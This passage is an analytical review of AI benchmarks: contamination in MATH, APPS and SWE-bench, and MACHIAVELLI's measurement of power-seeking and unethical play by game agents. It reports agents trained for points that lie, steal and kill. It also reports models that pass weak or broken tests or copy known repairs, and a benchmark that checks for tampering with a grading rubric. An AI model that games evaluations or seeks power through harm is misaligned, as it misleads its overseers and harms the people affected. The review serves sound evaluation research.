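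The timing exaggerated the error. Lewkowycz and colleagues list 6.9% as the best previously published score, so if the contest had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. The record on a given date depends partly on which papers happen to be out, and a single paper can raise it substantially.

Even so, the episode shows why people find benchmarks useful. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do. A vague belief like that is hard to refute, but a forecast of 12.7% can be clearly wrong. Minerva also passed 40% with about 5 × 10¹¹ parameters, far fewer than the 10³⁵ in the earlier extrapolation. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that size alone would not be enough, but better training data and repeated sampling raised scores much further than their trend line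 suggested.

Forecasters have since done better, at least on some tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics test, and an actual score of 40.7%. For a set of cybersecurity tasks in the same survey, the median forecast was 62%, but the actual score was 82%.

### Altered problems and truncated problems

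High scores could also come from contamination, since MATH's problems and solutions are all online. Lewkowycz and colleagues searched the mathematical web pages in Minerva's training data for the 100 problems it had solved most consistently, and found no copies. They also changed the wording or numbers in 20 problems that the model had solved, and saw no clear drop in accuracy. Minerva therefore seems to have relied little on memorised answers, but these checks don't cover models with other training data.

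Huang and colleagues ran a larger test in 2025. Twelve doctoral students rewrote each of the 279 level-5 problems in two ways, changing as little of the text as possible. The original method of solution still works on the simple version but fails on the hard one. Both versions have new answers, so a model that repeats the original answer is marked wrong. Results for five of the 18 models tested are shown below.

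| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath-13B's results fit the pattern expected from memorisation. It solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's training set but only 5% of those from the test set, and it failed most of the problems it had solved once their numbers changed. o1-mini's score did not fall on the simple version, so memorised answers can explain very little of that score.

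Every model did worse on the hard version, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the students had deliberately made those problems harder. The mistakes are more informative. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a talk. The chance that the three are in consecutive seats is 10/120, or 1/12. The hard version puts the speakers in order and requires the second to sit next to both the first and the third. When the three are in consecutive seats, the second speaker is in the middle a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36.

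Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this modified problem wrong in half of 20 attempts, and in 30% of those failures it treated the problem as the original. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors from each of two models and estimated that memorised methods caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that a model can learn a technique well and still use it where it no longer applies.

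Wu and colleagues found much more direct evidence of contamination. They gave models only the first part of each problem and checked whether the models could reproduce the rest word for word. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", one Qwen model continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and correctly answered 7, although the number 2²⁴ can't be worked out from the opening words.

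The table shows how often two models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing the first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Meta's Llama model. On LiveMathBench, which has newer problems, the Qwen model's score fell to 2%. This drop would be expected if the older problems had been in its training data.

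Contamination also helps to explain why other researchers found that Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when training rewarded answers at random. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect, then repeated the training with newly generated arithmetic problems, on which correct rewards produced steady gains and random rewards did not. They conclude that random rewards had merely helped the model to retrieve what it had memorised. Long arithmetic problems are quite different from competition problems, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the completed questions leave little doubt about the contamination, so a high MATH-500 score from these Qwen models is poor evidence of skill.

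New competitions avoid the problem of old questions, which models may have memorised. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an October update on AI capabilities, reports that several general-purpose models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. They solved five of the six problems under competition-like conditions, which they could not have done just by memorising MATH.

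### FrontierMath and unsolved problems

After MATH was saturated, researchers moved to harder tests. *MathNet* (2026) collects 30,676 olympiad-level problems from 47 countries, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.4% on its problem-solving benchmark. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is well beyond the level of school competitions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. The problems are not public, and a program can check the answers.

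Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a later model, reports 98% for that model.

The last of these scores comes from a revised version of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 more. If all 19 had wrong official answers, even a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the old set. Part of the jump from 38% to 98% may come from these revisions. The progress is still very large, since changes to 19 of the 50 problems could not alone have raised GPT-5 Pro's 13% to a nearly perfect score.

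OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and, by Epoch's count, has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch withholds the other 20. If access had helped, OpenAI's models should do better on the 28 shared problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the withheld ones. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the shared problems and 42% of the withheld ones. Given the number of problems, neither gap is large enough to show whether access helped.

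*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) changed the kind of task as well as its difficulty. It uses 68 conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Unlike a boxed answer, a Lean proof fails if the derivation is faulty, and checking it doesn't require an answer key, which might be wrong. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem.

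That 3% is not directly comparable with 98% on Tier 4. The set contained only open Erdős problems, which excluded any that an AI system had already solved, so a low score was likely. It would also have been hard to imagine a model that scored 6.9% on MATH solving even two problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve.

### Whether mathematics carries over to other tasks

MATH matters for generality mainly if skill in mathematics also improves other skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* treats this as a reason to watch mathematics closely, since better mathematical reasoning also helps with tasks such as verifying software and solving scientific problems. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) cites cognitive neuroscience research suggesting that, in people too, learning mathematics improves reasoning more widely.

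Huan and colleagues tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to other areas, using more than 20 models trained for reasoning. For most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains did not carry over. Training method seemed to matter more than a model's size or design. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually improved in other areas too, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at ordinary tasks.

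Those models differed in many ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions. The other wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. They then gave both copies four tests in each of three areas: mathematics, other reasoning (science, coding, medicine and planning), and ordinary tasks (such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation).

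| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| Imitation | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0% for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores they list average 51.0%.)

The two copies improved by similar amounts in mathematics, but their scores on other tests differed widely. On a coding test, the original model scored 29.7%, the copy trained by imitation 21.9% and the copy trained by reinforcement learning 40.6%. On a test of following instructions, imitation lowered the score from 69.2% to 42.3%, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged at 70.0%. The mathematics scores alone would not have shown that the copy trained by imitation had become much worse at following instructions.

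Much of the average gain in other reasoning comes from one planning test, on which the original model scored 10.7% and both copies scored above 65%. Such a large rise after training on mathematics alone may mean that the original model often failed to give its answers in the expected form. Without that test, the average gain from reinforcement learning falls from about 21 points to 9.5, and the gain from imitation falls from 15 points to about 1.

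Huan and colleagues suggest that imitation does more damage because it changes a model's internal workings more. Their measurements only partly support this explanation, so it is weaker than the finding about training methods itself. On ordinary tasks, the copy trained by imitation had shifted about as much as the copy trained with reinforcement learning (38.2 and 36.9 on their scale), yet the two copies' scores were 32 points apart.

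A rise in a MATH score is therefore some evidence of wider ability if it came from reinforcement learning, and very little if it came from imitating solutions, but the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Differences between developers' models also suggest that a model's ability in mathematics can differ from its ability in other fields. Epoch AI's *AI in math* compares models' results in particular fields with their overall standing across many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude models have tended to do worse in mathematics and better in software engineering than their overall standing would predict, although the gap in mathematics had almost closed by Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

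## APPS, programs judged by running them on test cases

APPS, released in May 2021, tests whether a model can turn a description in ordinary English into a working program. As with MATH, a computer does the marking. Many different programs can solve the same problem, so the computer runs the model's program on a set of inputs and checks the outputs rather than comparing the program with an answer key. A wrong program can pass if the inputs are too few or too easy, and this happened often in APPS. Researchers have mostly moved on to newer tests, including some made from repairs to real software, but those turned out to have serious faults as well.

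### Problems and test cases

Hendrycks and colleagues collected the 10,000 problems from sites such as Codeforces and Kattis, where programmers practise and compete. The descriptions average 293 words. Half of the problems are for training models and half are for testing them. The team sorted the problems into three difficulty levels using the original sites' ratings.

| Level | Problems in the test half | Typical problem |
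|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 1,000 | Count the vowels in a string; suits programmers with one or two years' experience |
| Interview | 3,000 | Work with data structures such as trees or graphs, as in a technical job interview |
| Competition | 1,000 | Problems from the most advanced school and college contests |

One problem gives a string of digits from 1 to 9 and asks how many of its substrings are even numbers. "1234" has six: 2, 12, 4, 34, 234 and 1234. A version of GPT-2 wrote a program that checks every substring, and it passed all 18 test cases. A substring is even if its last digit is even, and an even digit in position i ends i substrings, so a faster method is to add up the positions of the even digits (2 + 4 = 6). For a string of 10,000 digits, GPT-2's program would check about 50 million substrings, while the faster method would read each digit once.

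The model receives the description, usually with a few sample inputs and outputs, but not the full set of test cases. Problems in the test half average about 21 cases each, although some have only two.

### Part marks and strict accuracy

APPS has two scores. The test-case average gives part marks, so a program that passes 18 of 20 cases earns 90% for that problem. Under strict accuracy the same program earns nothing. If there are P problems, and the program for problem p passes m out of its C test cases, then

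test-case average = (1/P) × the sum of m/C over all problems,

strict accuracy = (1/P) × the number of problems for which m = C.

Strict accuracy is closer to what a user needs, since a payroll program that is right for only 90% of employees is not much use. Hendrycks and colleagues added the milder score because early models fully solved so few problems that strict accuracy could have hidden real improvements. They expected later researchers to stop using the milder score.

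Partial credit can also go to programs that do nothing useful. If a problem has a yes-or-no answer and the correct answer is "NO" in half its test cases, a program that always prints "NO" scores 50%. The test-case average and strict accuracy can also rank models differently. On interview problems, GPT-Neo, an open model trained partly on code, scored higher than the larger GPT-2 on the test-case average (9.85% to 9.11%) but lower on strict accuracy (0.57% to 0.70%). The gap in strict accuracy is only about four problems out of 3,000, so neither model was clearly better.

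Later papers have sometimes confused strict scores with test-case averages. A revised version of *MoTCoder* (2023), which introduces a method of training models to write modular code, lists GPT-2's test-case average on interview problems, 9.11%, in a table of strict scores. This makes GPT-2 appear to outperform StarCoder, a much larger model built for programming, which scored 6.89%.

Running the programs is still much better than judging them by their text. BLEU, an older measure, scores a program by how closely its wording resembles a human solution. GPT-Neo's BLEU score rose from 27.1 on introductory problems to 29.3 on competition problems, while its strict accuracy fell from 3.9% to zero.

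### One attempt or many

A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, and reported its results as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes every test case. To estimate it for one problem, a tester collects n attempts, counts the c that pass, and calculates

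pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

Suppose a model makes n = 10 attempts and c = 2 of them pass. For k = 1, pass@k is 1 − 8/10, or 20%. For k = 5, 56 of the 252 ways to choose five attempts contain only failures, so pass@k is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. For k = 9, it is 100%, because only eight attempts failed. A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, gives 67% for k = 5, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it is biased.

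Codex solved 0.14% of interview problems in one attempt and 3.70% when given 1,000 attempts. If every problem had been equally hard, a 0.14% chance per attempt would have produced at least one success in 1,000 attempts on about 75% of them. Codex therefore had a reasonable chance on a few problems and almost none on the rest, even with 1,000 attempts.

A high pass@k is only useful to someone who can tell which attempt is right. Chen and colleagues compare it to letting an oracle that knows the test cases pick the best program. A real user may have only the examples in the problem description. When the researchers threw out programs that failed three such examples and submitted one of the rest, Codex scored 2.64% on interview problems. Filtering with the examples therefore kept most of the benefit of 1,000 attempts.

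### Scores on the interview level

Some forecasts of general AI require a score of 90% on the interview level. In early tests, GPT-3 solved only three of the 5,000 test problems, one of them at interview level. About 59% of its programs for introductory problems had syntax errors that stopped them from running. The error rate was about 3% for GPT-Neo, a far smaller model that had been trained on APPS's training problems.

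| System | How it produced its answers | Interview problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | One attempt | 0.03% |
| GPT-2, larger version | One attempt | 0.70% |
| Codex | 1,000 attempts | 3.70% |
| AlphaCode, 1 billion parameters | 5 submissions chosen from 50,000 attempts | 9.66% |
| GPT-4 with CodeChain | Revision of earlier programs | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o | One attempt | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o with SEMAG | Repeated planning, testing and debugging | 80.4%, on a small sample |

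The AlphaCode figure comes from DeepMind's *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), and the CodeChain figure comes from the survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025). The most useful result is probably GPT-4o's 55.6%, which *MoTCoder* reports for a single attempt without filtering by the examples. The best single-attempt score in this table rose from under 1% to over 50% in three years.

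*SEMAG* (Peng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score. Its system has GPT-4o write a program and run it on the sample cases. If the program fails, the model makes a plan, tries again, and debugs the program using a record of its variables as it runs. If that fails too, several copies of the model propose solutions and another copy chooses among them. But the test used only 139 APPS problems, of which about 46 seem to have been at interview level. With so few, chance in which problems were sampled could shift the score by about 12 points either way. On all 139 problems, the system raised GPT-4o's score from 47.5% to 67.6%, which means that much of the improvement comes from the harness.

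GPT-4o came out in May 2024. APPS scores from the developers of more recent leading models are hard to find, and there may be none. Judging by their results on other programming tests, those models would probably do much better than GPT-4o, but the published scores don't show whether they would score above 90%. Interest has moved to other benchmarks. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which rates benchmarks partly by how widely they are used, counts 57 uses of SWE-bench and 56 of a recent version of LiveCodeBench.

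### Wrong programs that pass

A program that passes every test case may still be wrong on other inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues checked for this in the problems with the fewest test cases. Of the 12 GPT-Neo programs that passed problems with two test cases, 8 were wrong. Of the 6 that passed problems with three, 1 was wrong.

They nevertheless reported a false-positive rate below 1%, because they divided the 8 wrong programs by the 886 two-case problems that GPT-Neo had not really solved. That is a fair estimate of how often a wrong program passes the tests. But two-thirds of GPT-Neo's passes on these problems were false, and anyone reading its score would want to know that.

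DeepMind estimated this second rate for APPS as a whole by reading one passing program for each of 50 problems that a version of AlphaCode had apparently solved. Its researchers judged 60% of the programs wrong. Another 10% were correct but too slow, like a program that checks every substring when it only needs to look at each digit.

The 60% figure doesn't apply to every model. Suppose that a model truly solves a share s of the problems, and that its wrong programs pass by accident at a rate f. The share of its passes that are false is then

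(1 − s)f / (s + (1 − s)f).

If 1% of wrong programs pass the tests, about half the passes are false for a model that truly solves 1% of problems, but only about 1% are false for a model that solves half of them. AlphaCode was a weak model by today's standards, and it made 10,000 attempts at each problem, so wrong programs had many more chances to pass. GPT-4o's single-attempt score is probably much more reliable. It could still be several points too high, because a strong model's mistakes often affect only a few unusual inputs, which a short set of tests may miss.

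DeepMind also showed how to improve the tests when it built its own benchmark, CodeContests. It made new inputs by altering existing ones, for example by changing a number slightly or swapping two characters. It ran 30 correct programs written by people on each new input and kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output. It also removed problems that still had too few tests.

| Problem set | Average tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
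|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests before the changes | 12 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests after the changes | 204 | 4% | 46% |

Each rate comes from only 50 programs, so the true figure for APPS could plausibly be from about 45% to 75%. The difference from the 4% for CodeContests is still far too large to be luck, especially as AlphaCode had a million attempts at each CodeContests problem. The extra tests were much less effective at screening out slow programs.

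### Dated problems and LiveCodeBench

Even perfect test cases can't show whether a model wrote a program itself or remembered it. Chen and colleagues found more than ten public code collections with solutions to Codeforces problems, which make up part of APPS. They therefore wrote 164 new problems by hand for their benchmark, HumanEval. *MoTCoder* reports that the training problems in CodeContests overlap with the test problems in APPS, so a model trained on CodeContests may already have seen some of the APPS test problems.

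Hendrycks and colleagues argued that memorisation could not explain all of the models' performance, because the models did worse on harder problems, whereas a model that had only memorised the answers should do equally well at every level. This is weak evidence, because solutions to easy problems are probably shorter and more common online, which should make them easier to memorise.

DeepMind's final test of AlphaCode used only problems newer than its training data. All the training data had appeared by 14 July 2021, and the test problems were published after 21 September.

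LiveCodeBench, introduced in 2024, lets testers use this method on any model. Its maintainers keep adding new competition problems and record when each one came out. A tester can score a model only on problems released after its training data ends, or compare its scores on problems from before and after that date. If a model solves 60% of the problems from the months before and 30% of those from the months after, contamination is a likely cause. The newer problems might also be harder, so it helps to check whether models with more recent training data show the same drop at that date.

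LiveCodeBench has 1,055 problems and is not yet saturated, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab catalogue page *LiveCodeBench*. Peng and colleagues also tested their debugging system on 140 LiveCodeBench problems released after GPT-4o's training data ends. The system raised GPT-4o's score from 46.4% to 65.0%, nearly the same gain as on APPS, which suggests that the APPS gain did not depend much on remembered solutions.

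Selecting problems by date works only for a while. A problem from early 2024 is too recent to be in GPT-4o's training data but is probably in the training data of a model from 2026, so the maintainers have to keep adding problems, and scores from different periods may not be comparable. LiveCodeBench also keeps the basic format of APPS, in which the model writes a short, self-contained program to solve a fully described puzzle.

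### Repairs to real software

Programmers spend much of their time changing large programs that other people wrote. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests this with real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the model gets a report and the project's code from before the fix, and must repair it. Some hidden tests fail on the old code and should pass after the repair. Others check that the repair has not broken anything else. The model earns credit for a task only if its repair passes all the tests, the same rule as strict accuracy.

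Many of the original tasks were unfair or unclear. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Developers soon used it routinely to advertise new models. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Progress had slowed, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the test was responsible.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One task asked for a new feature in a diagram tool, and the tests required a function called "get_annotation". The task description never mentioned that name, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for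 features that the task description did not ask for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests covered three.

These flawed tasks make up about 82 of the 500, or 16%. If none of them were solvable, a perfect programmer would score only about 84%, barely above the best model's score. The audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so we can't infer much from the 59.4% about the rest of the test, which may have fewer or different flaws.

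OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it referred to a parameter that the tests required but the report did not mention, and recalled which later version of the software had added it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different developers about what they remembered. All three reproduced details of some tasks or repairs, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave an exact repair after seeing only the task's identification number. This shows that contamination affected models from several companies, but not how many points it added to their scores.

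OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew this recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. Neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks, so both would have missed any faults in them.

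Some tests were again too strict, and some instructions were incomplete or misleading. Other tests let incomplete repairs pass, the same weakness as in APPS. The engineers named this weakness as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents found it in only 4.1%.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and none of the broken ones would score 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It may have guessed the missing requirements, benefited from weak tests, seen the repairs before or copied them from the projects' own histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied repairs in this last way.

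Broken tasks make up only about 30% of the test, so they alone can't explain the rise from 23.3% to 80.3%. Models almost certainly got better at repairing software. But a difference of a few points between two leading models on either version of SWE-bench is very weak evidence that one is the better programmer.

### What coding ability implies for generality

Programming may be a better sign of generality than knowledge or mathematics, because code can be used for many other tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues call it an "extraordinarily general tool". A model that can write and run programs can search a million records or draw a chart from a table of sales, even if it couldn't do either reliably without code. The benefit depends on the harness, since a model that can't run its programs gets much less use out of them.

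Hendrycks and colleagues also say that a high APPS score would show an ability to understand human intent. This seems too generous. The descriptions on competition sites have to tell thousands of strangers exactly what to do, so they state the input format, the limits on input size and the expected output. Someone has already decided what the program is for and what counts as success, and has reduced the task to something a short program can do. In many jobs, that work is the hardest part. A hotel manager who asks for a booking system may not have thought about what should happen when two guests reserve the last room at the same moment, and a good programmer would ask.

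SWE-bench comes closer to this kind of work because its problem reports are often vague. But the auditors had good reason to count vague reports as faults when the hidden tests required details that no programmer could have worked out. Automatic marking requires a fixed definition of success, and a test is fairer when its instructions include that definition. However, clearer instructions also make the test a weaker measure of whether a model can work out for itself what someone needs. Strict scoring can extend beyond code. *DAYJOB* (2026) tests professional work, and the best model fully completed 24.7% of its healthcare attempts, but there too somebody had to define a finished job in advance.

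## MACHIAVELLI, a test of power-seeking and harm in text games

In MACHIAVELLI, released in 2023, an agent plays text games in which it can often get ahead by lying, stealing or killing. The benchmark records both how well the agent plays and how much harm it does, rather than checking answers against a key. Results from November 2025 show that an agent can learn to play much better than random play while doing only slightly more harm. They also show that an agent can look well behaved just because it plays badly.

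### From a scene to a score

The benchmark consists of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than 572,000 annotated scenes, and it reserves 30 of the games for testing. The player reads a scene and picks an action from a list, which leads to the next scene. The settings vary widely, and the test games include Undercover Agent, Battlemage and A Midsummer Night's Choice.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains that a given action in a given scene always leads to the same next scene. The labels on that next scene can therefore serve as the action's score. In an invented example, the player is guarding a merchant's warehouse and finds an open cash box. The player can lock the box, take the money, or take the money and blame an apprentice. If the agent picks the third option, the player is richer in the next scene and the apprentice is out of work.

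| Label | What it records | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Points | Progress towards the game's goals | A gain, if getting rich is one of the goals |
| Power | Changes in physical energy, money, well-being and social influence | More money |
| Disutility | Whether other characters are worse off | Yes, the apprentice |
| Ethical violations | Which of 13 kinds of wrongdoing took place | Stealing and deception |

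To measure power, testers add up the changes over each playthrough and take the average:

Power = (1/k) × the sum over k playthroughs of (E_energy + E_money + E_well-being + E_influence).

Each E is the total of one kind of change over all the scenes in a playthrough. Physical energy is counted in watts, and well-being is the agent's influence on how other characters fare. If the four totals add up to 12 in one playthrough and 18 in another, the agent's power is the average, 15. Watts and coins are different units, so the result must depend partly on how the benchmark's makers scaled them.

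Disutility and violations are simpler counts. Mujtaba and colleagues define disutility as the number of scenes in which the player's action leaves other characters worse off, so a scene where the player insults a guard adds as much as one where the player burns down a village.

Testers then scale the totals for power, disutility and violations so that random play scores 100, but they report points as a percentage of all the points available in the game.

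An agent that scores 100 does as much harm as one that chooses from the listed actions at random. Many of those actions are harmful, so a score of 100 doesn't mean that an agent is harmless. The totals also aren't adjusted for the length of a playthrough. An agent that keeps its character alive for longer has more chances to do harm, and this alone could account for some of the extra harm that skilled players do.

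### Results for five ways of playing

Mujtaba and colleagues tested their agents on only ten of the 30 test games because training an agent took several hours per game. They chose games that covered the ethical labels well.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one agent to earn as many points as possible and another to do the same with a penalty for harm. They trained a separate copy of each agent for every game, for 50,000 steps each. They also tested Llama 2 7B, a small language model from Meta, without training it on the games. Its prompt contained the goals, the scene and the list of actions, and a second version of the prompt added a statement encouraging ethical behaviour.

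| Agent | Points | Power | Disutility | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 11.98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.67 | 163.7 | 176.6 | 162.1 |
| Trained with a penalty for harm | 27.65 | 106.3 | 106.3 | 105.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 12.84 | 101.0 | 97.9 | 103.6 |
| Llama 2 7B with the ethical prompt | 12.39 | 99.4 | 100.6 | 97.0 |

The agent trained for points scored about two and a half times as many points as random play and committed 62% more violations. Its training did not reward cruelty itself, so it presumably learned that harmful actions often led to points in these games, which is the danger the benchmark was built to expose.

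### Telling restraint from weak play

Mujtaba and colleagues observe that the Llama agents earned far fewer points than the agent trained for points but also committed fewer unethical actions, and that the version with the ethical prompt behaved better than random play. The table supports both statements, but neither is good evidence that Llama 2 gave up points to avoid harm. Its score was less than one percentage point above that of random play, so it may have been unable to profit from lying or stealing.

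One way to check is to imagine an agent with no restraint at all that plays expertly in some games and at random in the rest. Let p be the share of games in which it uses the strategy of the agent trained for points. On average it would earn

11.98 + 17.69p points

and score

100 + 62.05p for violations.

For any number of points, these two formulas show how many violations to expect from a player that is merely less skilled. An agent appears restrained only if it commits clearly fewer violations than that.

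| Agent | Points | Violations expected from lower skill alone | Actual violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.84 | 103.0 | 103.6 |
| Llama 2 7B with the ethical prompt | 12.39 | 101.4 | 97.0 |
| Trained with a penalty for harm | 27.65 | 155.0 | 105.7 |

Llama 2's score is almost exactly what you would expect from a less skilled agent. The ethical prompt may have helped a little, but Mujtaba and colleagues ran only ten playthroughs per agent and give no margin of error for these scores, so a four-point gap could be luck. The agent trained with a penalty scored about 49 points below the expected figure, which weak play can't explain.

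Llama 2 scored 81 for killing but 107 for deception and 111 for trespassing, so it wasn't choosing entirely at random. It may have been avoiding options that were obviously violent. Averages over all kinds of violation hide differences like these.

The same confusion affects other tests of conduct. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied an automatic detector of misbehaviour on 44 benchmarks, one of which checks whether a model tampers with the rubric used to grade it. Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, never tampered with the rubric in 50 attempts. It may have been unwilling to cheat, or it may never have worked out how.

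MASK, a 2025 benchmark of honesty that Guo and colleagues also used, has a better design. Testers first ask a model several questions to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else. They count a statement as a lie only if it contradicts the model's belief, so a model doesn't look dishonest just because it is ignorant. Testers using MACHIAVELLI could similarly find out whether an agent can win by ruthless play when told to, then see how it plays when left to choose.

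### Playing well with less harm

The other trained agent earned more points than random play and committed more violations. The agent trained with a penalty kept 89% of those extra points and avoided 91% of those extra violations, so most of the harm in these games was not needed to earn most of the points.

The method is fairly simple. During training, the agent keeps an estimate Q of the points that each action will eventually bring. A separate classifier, which the researchers call an artificial conscience, judges how harmful the action is. If its harm score passes a threshold, the agent uses

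Q′ = Q − λ,

where λ is the size of the penalty. Suppose that lying is worth 6 points, telling the truth is worth 5, and λ is 2. The lie is now worth only 4, so the agent tells the truth and gives up one point. If the lie were worth 10, the agent would still tell it. The penalty therefore works best when a harmless action is nearly as profitable as the harmful one, which must have happened often in the ten games.

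Mujtaba and colleagues developed another method that changes an agent's choices during play and requires no retraining. The agent trained for points gives each action a probability, and classifiers give each action another probability based on how harmless it looks. The final probability is

π = (1 − α) × P_points + α × P_harmless.

If the agent would steal with a probability of 80% and the classifier assigns stealing a probability of 10%, setting α to 0.5 lowers the agent's probability of stealing to 45%. A user can change α at any time, or use the method against a particular kind of wrongdoing.

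With α at 0.5, violations fell from 162 to about 100, but the agent's points also fell to 15.6, a loss of about four-fifths of its advantage over random play. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms training with a penalty in ethical behaviour, but the agent trained with a penalty committed only slightly more violations and lost only about a ninth of its advantage. By the formulas above, an unrestrained player with 15.6 points would score about 113 for violations. The method therefore produced some restraint, but much of the drop in violations came from worse play.

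False alarms from the classifiers may explain some of the lost points. Labels such as killing applied to only about 100 of the choices in the data and did not apply to nearly 20,000. The classifiers were about 89% accurate on average. A classifier for killing with that accuracy would flag around 90 real cases and more than 2,000 harmless ones. Steering an agent away from harmless actions makes it play worse without reducing harm.

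The researchers also reversed their method to make the agents trained with a penalty behave worse. Violations involving deception, killing and intended harm rose nearly to the level of the agent trained only for points. The agents' good conduct in these games depended on the software around them as well as their training, so a harm score may not apply once someone changes that software.

### Stories that reward ruthlessness

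An agent trained for points does more harm partly because of how the games are written. A game writer who wants an exciting story may reward betrayal, and a player of Undercover Agent can hardly avoid spying and deception. Mujtaba and colleagues chose ten games with many kinds of wrongdoing, so their figure of 162 could be higher than the figure for all 30 test games, although they report that the ten preserve the overall mix of labels. The results don't show that seeking rewards in an office or a hospital raises wrongdoing by a similar amount.

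The fixed list of actions also limits what the benchmark can detect. A player can ask for more information, refuse to take part or suggest a compromise only if the game's author wrote that option, and can't invent a worse plan than those listed. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents away from killing and physical harm, deception and spying tended to increase. They suggest that the stories often offer a milder wrong as the alternative to a severe one, such as lying to a guard instead of killing him. Since the total counts both as violations, it might not improve when an agent switches from murder to lying.

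Mujtaba and colleagues included an "oracle" that used the labels to minimise one kind of wrongdoing at a time, but even this agent did not avoid harm altogether. It still scored 34 for deception when trying to avoid deception, and 43 for stealing when trying to avoid stealing. Some scenes may offer no option without a violation, or avoiding one violation may have led the oracle to a scene where it could not avoid another.

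### Labels that the player could not foresee

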